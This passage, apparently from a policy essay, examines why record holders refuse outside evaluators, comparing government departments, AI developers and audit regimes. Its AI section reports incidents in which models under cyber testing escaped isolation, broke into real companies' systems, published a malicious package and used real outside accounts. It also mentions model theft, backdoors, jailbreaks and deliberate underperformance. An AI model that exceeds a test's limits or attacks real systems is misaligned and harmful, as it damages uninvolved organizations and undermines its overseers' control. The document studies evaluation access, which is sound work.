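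If the department says it has no legal power to share, the economist who wants to evaluate the job-training scheme can get a government lawyer's written opinion that identifies one. If the department then says it has no staff to prepare the file, the economist can offer to pay for an analyst. Each new objection makes it more likely that the department does not want the study. But a department can have several real problems, and an official may mention only the most obvious one in a short letter.

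The economist should therefore ask the department at the start for a written list of every obstacle, and whether it would share the data if all of them were solved. An objection raised only after that is more suspicious, unless something has changed in the meantime. A vague answer is informative too, though a junior official may lack the authority to give a better one.

If the department still refuses, it has reasons beyond the ones it gave, but the test does not identify them. Officials might distrust the economist or want to keep control of the data, and neither would mean they expect a bad result.

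The holder also has to believe that the obstacle is gone. The British interviews showed that some officials did not understand the sharing powers they already had, so a new law may change nothing until someone explains it to them. The researchers' promise of anonymity did not persuade the police agencies. An indemnity from the treasury or a ruling from the regulator would be harder to doubt than an assurance from the person asking.

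If a holder agrees to share data once the obstacle it cited is gone, that is good evidence that its refusal was sincere, but only if it then provides usable data. A department can agree and then send an economist a file without the dates needed for the analysis.

### Comparing the evaluator with people who cannot publish

Holders that refuse an independent evaluator often give sensitive material to contractors, consultants or other parts of government. If the department has already sent its list of participants to a consulting firm, the records cannot be too disorganized to extract, and a claim that the law forbids any release looks doubtful. One remaining difference is that the department can keep the consultants' report private, while the economist intends to publish. Contracts and procurement notices may show who has received the data, and the economist can also ask.

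Little theory exists to guide this comparison. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) observe in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* that research on disclosure has neglected whom organizations choose to tell. An evaluator has to check each case, starting with whether the consultants received the same material. They may have received totals instead of named records. They may also have worked under the department's instructions, and the law can treat sharing data with them differently from giving it to an independent researcher. A contractor that leaks the data can lose its contract, whereas the department may have no similar way to penalize an academic.

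Even a clear difference in treatment does not prove that the holder fears bad findings, because publication can also expose people's identities or help competitors. To separate these worries, the evaluator can offer to let the holder remove an agreed list of secrets from the report and correct factual errors, while the evaluator keeps the final say on the conclusions. A holder concerned only about secrecy and accuracy should welcome this offer. If it also insists on approving the conclusions, it wants to control what the evaluator says about it.

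A holder that gives the material to nobody may face a real legal barrier, or it may be secretive about everything.

### Looking at the alternatives

A holder that cannot share what an evaluator requests, but wants to know whether its program works, has a reason to suggest another way of finding out. For example, a department that refuses to release names to an economist might offer to run the economist's code on its own computers, or to provide records from a single region. Such offers take work to prepare, and a department that hopes the economist will go away has little reason to make them. Administrators whom Campbell called "experimental", who are committed to solving a problem rather than to one solution, should be especially willing to make such offers.

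A holder's failure to offer access is weak evidence that it does not want to share, because busy officials may not know what is technically possible or may not reply at all. The evaluator can learn more by proposing several options and asking what is wrong with each. If the holder rejects them all, including one that the evaluator would pay for and that keeps the data on the holder's own computers, cost and privacy are unlikely to explain the refusal.

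Some alternatives are designed to produce a flattering answer. In a satirical passage, Campbell advises trapped administrators to collect testimonials from grateful participants, or to compare people who completed a training program with those who dropped out. People who finish tend to be more determined and have more stable families, so they would probably do better even if the training were worthless. If the department offers the economist this comparison in place of the tax records, it is offering a study that will almost certainly favor the scheme.

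Selected documents cause a similar problem. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones, so the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. If the holder chooses which ten documents out of a thousand to share, an evaluator should be just as wary, and should ask for a full index and pick documents from it at random. Whatever alternative the holder offers, the evaluator should also ask which results would count against the program, and get the answer in writing before anyone runs the analysis.

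## Why AI developers limit outside access

AI developers rarely refuse evaluators all access. More often they let evaluators prompt a model but withhold its weights, or share an internal document with its most revealing paragraphs redacted. They cite theft, competition, staff time and the law. Critics suspect that companies also want to avoid bad news. Events since 2023, most of them in the summer and autumn of 2026, show how valid each reason is.

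### Theft and tampering

After a single theft, a developer cannot regain control of its model. Every evaluator with deep access gives attackers more laptops, passwords and people to target, and a small nonprofit is unlikely to keep out a foreign intelligence service. The theft of METR's API key shows that attackers go after evaluators.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the risks of outside access into seven categories. A taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, released the paper in May. It draws on three online workshops and a total of 39 experts, including people from AI companies and from evaluators. Google funded the project and has an interest in how dangerous access appears, because it decides how much outsiders see of its own models. But the paper rejects blanket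 restrictions and argues for shared rules that would make access easier to grant.

| Risk | What happens | RUSI's example | Who had the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training another model on the outputs | OpenAI's 2025 suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models | Users of OpenAI's API |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the methods to build a similar model | A man charged with stealing details of Google's AI data centers | An employee |
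| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals | Anyone, since the original model was free to download |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone tricks an unaltered model into ignoring its safeguards | A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could leak private files | Anyone who could send the user an email |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 | Approved outside researchers |
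| Credential compromise | An attacker uses a stolen login | The theft of access tokens from a sales chatbot | A software supplier |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the work ends | A contractor for Anthropic that left a folder open to the public | A contractor |

The taskforce treats weaponization, the use of a model to do harm in the world, as a possible result of the other seven.

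Only the LLaMA leak involved outsiders who had received a model to study it. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not necessarily come from third-party evaluations and that some of the threats are hypothetical. The examples show that these attacks happen, but they are much weaker evidence that attackers commonly gain access through evaluators. However, few evaluators have had deep access for long enough to establish a track record either way.

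The taskforce also rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. These are some of the ratings in its Access-Risk Matrix:

| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
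| Change the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| See the training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |
| See test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A "High" rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. It doesn't measure how likely the attack is. Reading a model's internals rates High for theft because a thief has to reach the weights to take them, and the rating is the same however careful the evaluator is. A developer that cites the matrix to justify a refusal still has to estimate how likely an attack through the evaluator in question is. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect people to revise them.

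The matrix also has a single row for reading a model's internals, whether the evaluator takes a copy away or works on the developer's computers. The LLaMA leak shows how much this matters. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model, weights included, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That is a very good reason not to hand over weights. It is a poor reason to refuse the "de facto white-box" arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, in which the evaluator never holds a copy. (RUSI's list of security controls comes up again in the section on specifying access.)

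Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access overall, and access to prompting and test results as the least dangerous. Developers still guard their internal test results closely. Security may be part of the reason, since a leaked list of a model's weaknesses would help an attacker, but it is probably not the main one.

### Tests that reached real systems

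The RUSI paper focuses more on what people might do with a model than on what a model might do by itself. Two months after it was published, several companies discovered that models under test had broken into real organizations' computers.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test it ran itself, its models had escaped isolation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs.

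All three incidents involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a security company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry removed it. In a third, the model broke into a company's application, then identified the target as real and stopped. The earliest incident happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until late July. The two victims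 Anthropic had reached before publishing had not noticed either.

OpenAI (2026) reported two more cases on August 4. One was another attack on a real website from Irregular's environment. The other happened at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access so they could work as a human attacker would. The institute's staff noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved an OpenAI model that used real outside accounts and services, and the other 17 involved another lab's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its Mythos 5 model took a series of unauthorized actions during the institute's testing.

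Anthropic responded by stopping all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records. By early September it had added real-time monitoring, better-sealed test environments and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). It also promised to check its vendors more rigorously. OpenAI announced a review of how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, how testers should handle passwords, and when they must stop a test, but it did not say what the new rules would be.

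These incidents give developers a stronger argument for caution than anything in the RUSI table, because organizations were harmed during actual evaluations. But the argument applies only to some requests. The models' task was to attack something, and their usual protections against hacking were switched off. Reading a training log or interviewing an engineer doesn't create that danger.

The incidents also do not show that testing is safer when the developer runs it. The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes it as the work of a swarm of agents. Anthropic has acknowledged that it could have checked for internet access before the exercises began. The AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, caught the problem faster than any other party.

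An outside review also led Anthropic to a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it then disclosed as well. In August, while assembling records for METR, its staff found the incident in a set of runs that the original search had missed.

### Trade secrets and rivals

An evaluator with deep access may learn which data a company trains on, how it filters that data, and which promising ideas failed, and no contract can make them forget it. Knowing any of this could save a rival months. In the RUSI matrix, training data rates High for capability reconstruction because it includes methods and techniques that amount to a blueprint for the model.

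The field is also small, and people change jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their own careers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, and Korbak had worked at Anthropic. None of this is improper, but a company that opens its files to an evaluator may find that person working for a competitor a year later.

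Developers already accept the risk of leaked secrets with their own employees, who know far more than a visiting evaluator and sometimes leave for rivals. The man charged with stealing Google's secrets was an employee. An evaluator who reads a few documents under a confidentiality agreement therefore adds little risk, though one who spends months inside a company and sits in on research meetings adds more.

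Disputes over distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, have made companies more protective of what their models write, too. In January 2025 OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated queries to copy OpenAI's models this way. The allegation was abuse of the ordinary API, not a break-in. The US government said it was looking into Chinese companies' use of the technique.

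Refusing evaluators does little to prevent distillation, because any paying customer can attempt it. But evaluators often ask for things that customers cannot buy, such as raw chains of thought, token probabilities and the outputs of unreleased models. Developers worry about sharing these because they are more useful for copying a model than finished answers are, but evaluators need them to catch a model that is deliberately underperforming. Copying a model takes an enormous number of outputs, and a developer can count an evaluator's queries, so this conflict is smaller than it looks.

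A harder conflict arises when what a company keeps secret is itself the safety problem. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported concerns about whether people could monitor OpenAI's Astra model, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A model's design is a trade secret, but the public has an interest in whether anyone can still follow the model's reasoning, and an evaluator may be unable to determine that without learning something about the design. A company that withholds such a design for a sound commercial reason could therefore also be hiding a serious risk.

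### Time and staff

A developer finishes a model shortly before releasing it, so outsiders want access when its engineers are busiest. Someone has to create accounts, explain how to run the model properly and answer questions when the results look odd. Delaying the release another month for an evaluator might mean losing customers to a competitor that did not wait.

OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, became the usual example of how this pressure affects testing. METR had access to it for about three weeks and wrote afterwards that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple software to let it act as an agent, and that more effort would probably have led to better performance. Evaluators who don't have time to find a model's best performance will tend to report that it is less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

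Developers sometimes also complain that outsiders run tests badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and it recommends ways to design valid tests of current models. The complaint is fair, and it supports giving evaluators more time and help. A developer that makes it while allowing evaluators only three weeks is partly responsible for the problem.

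METR and other groups have since made access arrangements that continue between model releases. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI first disclosed the break-in. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The code does not define sufficient access, as Hurel and colleagues point out, so a company could still argue that three weeks is enough.

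Finding records also takes much less work than it used to. A government department may need months to pull together a dataset. Anthropic began searching its 141,006 test runs with AI agents on a Thursday and had identified three incidents by the end of Friday. The search missed a fourth incident, which was discovered later, so someone still has to check what the agents produce. Even so, a lack of staff to find records is a much less convincing reason for an AI developer to give in 2026 than it was for a British local authority in 2020.

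Cyber evaluations are getting more expensive because, after the summer's incidents, they need live monitoring, a properly sealed environment and agreed rules for stopping. Large evaluators can probably afford this, but a university group may not.

### Lawsuits and confidentiality

A company's lawyer has good reason to dislike external evaluators, because their findings can be used against the company in court. Suppose an evaluator writes in March that a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and a user is harmed in June. In an American court, the user's lawyers can demand relevant documents from the company and probably from the evaluator too. The March report would help them argue that the company knew about the risk. A company can sometimes protect an internal analysis from disclosure by having its lawyers commission it, but it may lose that protection if it shows the analysis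 to outsiders.

It is hard to say how often fear of lawsuits has stopped an evaluation. A company that refused access for this reason would be unwise to say so in writing, so the lack of public examples means little. The behavior of the companies last summer suggests that the fear is not decisive. After Anthropic's models broke into three organizations, the company published an account of the break-ins while it was still trying to reach one of the victims, and admitted that better checks could have prevented them. A lawyer concerned only with liability would have advised disclosing less. However, Anthropic had to warn the victims in any case, so the story might well have come out anyway.

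Avoiding evaluation also carries a legal risk. If a model causes harm and the company had refused a test that would have revealed the fault, the refusal will look bad in court.

Developers also limit access to protect confidential information, a separate concern from liability. They hold customers' data, security details and private discussions among executives, and they need staff to follow rules about who sees what. Evaluators with permission to interview employees depend on those employees knowing what they may say. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 showed how serious the consequences can be when this goes wrong, regardless of who was at fault.

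The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals of the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni on October 1. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. On October 9 it said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. OpenAI has not published details of what it believes each person did.

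The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and never in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say the company was making up its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that he did his best to follow them. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety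 ahead of its short-term interests.

Neither side's account fully supports the common summary that OpenAI fired three people for passing secrets to METR. Only Korbak has connected his dismissal to METR, and he denies doing anything wrong. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was enforcing reasonable rules, punishing people for candor, or both. A company may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case.

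Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees who get a call from an evaluator now have to wonder which answers could get them fired, and the cautious choice is to say very little. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help OpenAI even if its own account is entirely correct, because they would also make real violations easier to prove.

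The three fired employees also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict auditors. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has not abandoned its commitment to safety. No public evidence links the dismissals to the narrow terms on which OpenAI agreed to accept outside evaluators that autumn.

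### Findings the developer would rather not have

A bad finding can delay a release, frighten customers or give lawmakers a reason to act, so developers have an incentive to restrict access. No developer gives fear of the results as its reason for doing so.

Differences in how much access companies grant are one sign that this fear plays a part. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some major developers embrace transparency while others allow almost no outside access to unreleased models. All of these companies could lose their weights to thieves or their methods to rivals. If those dangers ruled out deep access, no leading developer would grant it. Those that grant much less must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in having weaker security, fewer staff to spare or less willingness to hear bad news. The comparison doesn't show which, but a company that cites security should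 be able to explain why a competitor with just as much to lose can grant more access.

OpenAI requires evaluators by contract to get its written approval before publishing, which gives it more power than it needs to keep secrets out of a report. (The section on embedded evaluators covers how to write better terms.) METR admitted that it left some unflattering claims out of its four-company study, which shows that a developer can influence a report without using any such power.

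There is also good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI are not determined to avoid criticism. In May 2025 Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version of the model. In 2026 Anthropic let METR publish a review saying that it might already have crossed one of its own warning thresholds. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic began arranging for METR to see all the relevant transcripts, and OpenAI asked METR to investigate an embarrassing break-in that it could have kept internal.

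They are also the cases the public can see. If a developer blocks a harsh report, or never allows the evaluation that would have produced one, outsiders usually have no case to count. Published critical reviews tend to concern problems the company can describe as past or manageable. Anthropic released a later version of Opus 4 that it said behaved better than the one Apollo had tested. In its July post, it called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its makers intend). That may be correct, but it is also the more comfortable explanation for the company, which is why METR's access to the transcripts matters.

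The companies also had less choice than it may seem. Anthropic started its search after OpenAI's disclosure, when any developer that stayed silent would have seemed to be hiding something. OpenAI published its account of the AI Security Institute's tests a day after hearing from the institute, which was publishing its own account. Every developer therefore probably fears unwelcome findings, some more than others, but this fear seems to weaken when someone else already knows about the findings.

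The tests for pretext described earlier can help in assessing a particular refusal. Comparing developers' reasons with those of public bodies also helps, because a remedy that worked on a government department is more likely to work where the reasons match. The table includes every public-sector reason except poor data quality, which developers seldom cite, although Anthropic's overlooked test runs suggest that they sometimes could.

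| Developer's reason | Closest public-sector reason | How well events support it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could steal or alter the model | **None** | Well for handing over copies, poorly for tests on the developer's own computers |
| A test could harm outsiders | **None** | Very well for hacking tests with safeguards off, hardly at all for documents and interviews |
| Rivals could learn trade secrets | **None** | Fairly well for training methods and raw reasoning, though employees are a bigger risk |
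| Access takes time and staff | Cost and staff time | Less well than in 2025, except for hacking tests |
| Outsiders may run the tests badly | Fear of misinterpretation | Fairly well, but it favors giving evaluators more time |
| The evaluator's own security may be poor | Distrust of the requester | Fairly well after the errors at Irregular, though developers made similar ones |
| Findings could be used in a lawsuit | Blame without credit | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
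| Staff do not know what they may share | Legal uncertainty | Well, whichever account of the OpenAI dismissals is right |
| The developer wants to approve what evaluators publish | Loss of control | Well, since OpenAI's contracts require it |
| The findings may be unwelcome | Fear of unwelcome findings | Mixed: access varies widely between companies, but some have published harsh reviews |

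## What legal mandates achieved with reluctant record holders

When a holder refuses to share its records, a legislature can intervene. The mildest option is a legal gateway, which permits sharing but leaves the decision with the holder. A stronger option is a duty to share, which gives a named outsider a right to the records. For the economist studying the job-training scheme, a gateway would resolve the lawyer's doubts, but the manager could still ignore the email. Britain and the United States have tried both options, with very different results.

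### Permission to share in Britain

In April 2017 Parliament passed the Digital Economy Act, which gave listed public bodies clear powers to share personal data for certain purposes, such as finding people who qualify for help, recovering debts, catching fraud and supporting research. For research, the body holding the data first removes names and other identifying details. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, must approve the researchers, their project and the secure facility where they will work, and the body can refuse to share the data even after that approval.

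There are few figures on how much public bodies have used the Act, but early uptake was low enough that the government asked Busby and colleagues to find out why.

The Act resembled the test described earlier, in which someone removes the stated obstacle and asks again, but Parliament removed a legal obstacle for hundreds of bodies at once. Departments that already wanted to share, or had help with the work, could now go ahead. The Ministry of Justice, for example, used money from ADR UK to link court and prison records and open them to approved researchers. Departments that still held back must have had another reason or not understood that the law had changed.

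Years later, officials still disagreed about what the law allowed. In a follow-up to its 2023 review, the Office for Statistics Regulation heard from some people that the legislation did not allow data to be approved for a broad research theme instead of one narrow question. Others pointed out that officials had approved broad themes during the COVID-19 pandemic. An independent review of the Statistics Authority in March 2024 supported the second view, finding that people often used the law as an excuse and that it was "in fact enabling".

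One of the Act's safeguards may have discouraged sharing. Researchers who use the research power have to publish all their analyses, which stops a department from suppressing results it dislikes. The Office for Statistics Regulation warns that departments may be nervous about negative findings and about mistakes by analysts who do not understand the data. This is some of the clearest official acknowledgment of a fear that the interview studies hardly mention. When sharing is voluntary, the publication rule gives a nervous department another reason to refuse, whereas a duty to share would require it to accept publication.

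By 2025 some people inside government wanted stronger measures. PA Consulting's *Data-sharing* (2025), a study with the Office for National Statistics and another government body, drew on interviews with 29 experts from 20 organizations. The experts said that a lack of strong central mandates deterred departments from working together, and that separate budgets made the problem worse. The study proposed that ministers give each department's top official a formal mandate to share data. Senior officials responsible for data would also receive a "letter of responsibility", which a central digital office could enforce if necessary, according to Global Government Forum's *Formal data-sharing mandates should be introduced in UK public sector, suggests study* (2025). The statistics office has an interest in getting more data, but the experts' explanation fits what happened after 2017.

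The Digital Economy Act contains a firmer power, though researchers cannot use it. The Statistics Authority can issue a notice requiring a local council or a larger company to hand over data for official statistics, and ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse is a criminal offense. The Authority has less power over central government departments. If one refuses, the Authority can ask for an explanation and put the exchange before Parliament.

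### The American presumption of access

At a congressional hearing in September 2017, Steve Russell, who was presiding, said American agencies typically did not share administrative records with one another. He cited a 2013 report in which only 37% of federal managers said their programs had been evaluated in the previous five years. The Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking had just made 22 unanimous recommendations, according to the hearing record from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

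Congress put about half of these into the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act), which became law in January 2019. The act reversed the default for data requests from statistical agencies, such as the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. When one of them asks for data to develop evidence, other agencies must provide it "to the extent practicable". They can refuse if another statute forbids the sharing and leaves them no discretion, but a vague legal concern is no longer supposed to be enough.

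An outside economist cannot invoke the presumption and has to apply to a statistical agency for data the agency already holds. Federal tax records stayed under their own restrictive statute. The Act left the practical details to the White House budget office, which had to issue a rule that listed the statutes that justify a refusal, required timely delivery, and set out how agencies make and answer requests.

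Progress has been slow. A common website through which researchers can apply to all the statistical agencies opened in December 2022. In October 2024 the budget office issued a rule protecting those agencies' independence and the confidentiality of their data. But at the start of 2025, six years after the Act became law, it had still not issued the rule on the presumption of access. An agency could therefore support the principle of access and leave a request undecided for months without missing a deadline.

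In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records, mainly to look for waste and fraud. Some agencies opened sensitive systems within weeks, and privacy groups and unions sued. The order shows how quickly agencies can hand over records when the person asking has the president's backing. It did not help independent evaluators, because the administration chose who got access.

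### Auditors with a right to the records

Inspectors general are watchdogs who work inside American federal agencies. A 1978 law gave them access to all of their agencies' records, and for more than 20 years the Justice Department and the FBI complied with requests from the department's inspector general. But starting in 2010, the department and other agencies vetted and redacted sensitive documents before handing them over, according to *IG Independence Protected by Passage of Empowerment Act* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a group that campaigns for stronger watchdogs.

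Congress first tried to use its control of the department's budget. Section 218 of the 2015 funding law barred the department from spending money to withhold records from the inspector general, except where the 1978 law expressly allowed it. In *The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General’s Fiscal Year 2016*, Michael Horowitz (2015), then the inspector general, told a House subcommittee that some parts of the department had started to deliver records sooner, but that the FBI was refusing to comply because it read the law differently.

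In July 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, largely sided with the FBI. It concluded that the inspector general had no independent right to all of the department's grand jury, wiretap and consumer credit information, and that Section 218 had not made Congress's intention clear enough. *DOJ OIG Releases Statement Regarding OLC's July 23, 2015 Opinion* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2015) pointed out that Horowitz's office would have to get the department's permission to see some of the records it needed to investigate the department.

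Congress responded with a new funding condition for 2016, and this time the lawyers accepted it. An opinion from the Department of Justice (2016) concluded that the department "may (and must)" disregard the limits in the three secrecy laws when it answered the inspector general. But the condition would expire at the end of the fiscal year.

The Inspector General Empowerment Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, made the change permanent and extended it across government. Inspectors general now have timely access to all their agency's records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a statute expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access. An agency's lawyers can no longer infer that a general secrecy law applies to the inspector general.

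The Act also exempts inspectors general from the formal agreements that agencies had insisted on before an inspector general could compare two databases, for example to find people collecting the same benefit twice. Insisting on these agreements was a less obvious way to stall. POGO says they generally took more than a year even when everything went right.

Horowitz's later work suggests that the new law helped. For a 2019 report on the FBI's investigation of links between the Trump campaign and Russia, the inspector general's office examined more than a million documents, including wiretap applications and files on informants. The FBI might have provided many of them anyway, but the two sides had fought over just this sort of material.

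A legal right to see records does not give a watchdog everything it needs. Weeks after the Act passed, Horowitz (2017) told Congress in *Empowering the Inspectors General* that 12 inspector general posts were vacant, and he asked for the power to compel testimony. The president can also dismiss many of the people who hold the right. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate those who had sued. Their offices kept their legal access to records, but their successors had good reason to wonder whether they could use it safely. Gyges objected that Anthropic can end METR's role there, and a similar objection applies to inspectors general despite their legal right of access.

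The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, may have to go to court to get records because it sits outside the agencies it audits. By law, an agency has 20 days to answer GAO's written demand for records. If the dispute continues, GAO can sue unless the president or the budget director certifies that the records fall into certain protected categories.

GAO tested this power in a dispute over an energy task force that Vice President Dick Cheney led in 2001. Two Democratic congressmen wanted to know whom the task force had met, and GAO asked for the records. Cheney refused, arguing that GAO lacked authority to request them and that the request would intrude on confidential deliberations. Nobody issued a certificate that would have blocked a lawsuit. In February 2002 the head of GAO, David Walker, sued, the first time GAO had taken a federal official to court over access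 to records.

GAO lost *Walker v. Cheney* that December. Judge John Bates ruled that Walker could not bring the case, because Walker had suffered no personal injury and neither chamber of Congress, nor any committee, had demanded the records or authorized the lawsuit. Bates did not decide whether GAO had a right to the records. GAO did not appeal, and its 2003 report on the task force had large gaps. For years afterwards, agencies knew that GAO's threat to sue might be empty. Congress tried to fix this in January 2017 with a law confirming that GAO can sue for records. The law also gave GAO access to a national database of newly hired workers, which the health department had withheld.

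Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) has gained access more easily under a simpler law. The National Audit Act 1983 gives the NAO's head access, at all reasonable times, to the documents that an examination of a department reasonably requires, and officials must explain what the documents mean. The Act sets no fine for refusing. But the NAO reports to the House of Commons, whose Public Accounts Committee can question the department's top official in public, and few officials want to explain to the committee why auditors could not see the files.

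For years the NAO lacked that right at the BBC and could examine the broadcaster only by agreement. When the NAO studied the cost of radio programs in 2009, the BBC would not hand over details of presenters' pay unless the NAO's head signed a confidentiality agreement. He declined because he would have given up some control over what he told Parliament. The BBC's 2017 charter made the NAO its auditor and gave it much firmer rights. The 2009 dispute closely resembles the one over OpenAI's contracts with evaluators, which also let the company decide what outsiders may publish.

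### Chinese audit papers and the threat of delisting

The hardest refusal to overcome came from a foreign government. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read a firm's records of what it checked in an audit to judge whether the firm did enough work to approve the company's accounts.

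China would not let American inspectors check the auditors of Chinese companies, even though those companies could raise money from American investors. The South China Morning Post describes China's objection as one of national security, and the law firm DLA Piper (2022) notes that officials invoked state secrets laws.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, first tried to punish the accountants. It took action against the Chinese branches of the four largest accounting firms for failing to hand over documents in a fraud investigation. The firms initially faced a six-month ban on auditing companies whose shares trade in America, but they ended up paying $500,000 each, according to International Tax Review's *Sigh of relief for Big 4 in China*. Handing over the documents without permission could have broken Chinese law, so paying the fine was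 probably the less risky choice. The fine also did not penalize the Chinese government, which was refusing access.

In December 2020 the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act moved the threat to the companies. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government was obstructing inspections, shares of companies using the affected auditors would be barred from American markets. The PCAOB made its first such finding about China in 2021. Rappler (2023) reported that roughly 200 companies were at risk.

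China's position changed before any company reached the three-year limit. Orrick (2022), another law firm, dates the softening to April 2022. In August the two sides signed an agreement. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out the conditions that the board had decided would count as complete access:

- The PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
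- Inspectors would see complete audit papers, with nothing removed, and could keep what they needed.
- They could interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

The PCAOB then checked whether China would keep its word. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn inspecting eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They deliberately included kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned companies. They asked for documents in two batches, halfway through and at the end, to see whether both would arrive on time. Both did, and in December the board withdrew its finding against China. An AI evaluator could set almost the same conditions and test compliance with the same kind of trial.

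In May 2023 the PCAOB reported that its inspections had found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PricewaterhouseCoopers audits. Its staff believed that the auditors in these cases had not gathered enough evidence to support their work. This does not mean the companies' accounts were false. The results also cannot show how bad Chinese auditing was in general, because inspectors looked at only eight audits and chose them partly for their risk. The board said that it often finds similar problems when it first inspects a country. Still, nobody in America could have known about these failures while the audit papers stayed closed. Later that year the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

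The threat of delisting was probably the main reason China agreed to inspections. It agreed within two years of the new law, after more than a decade of failed negotiations. The PCAOB also attributes the agreement to the law, although it has an interest in praising a law that increased its power. China had other reasons to keep foreign investors happy in 2022, when its economy was weak. It may also have given up less than the agreement suggests. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. After they left, the right to inspect covered fewer of the companies whose papers China most wanted to protect.

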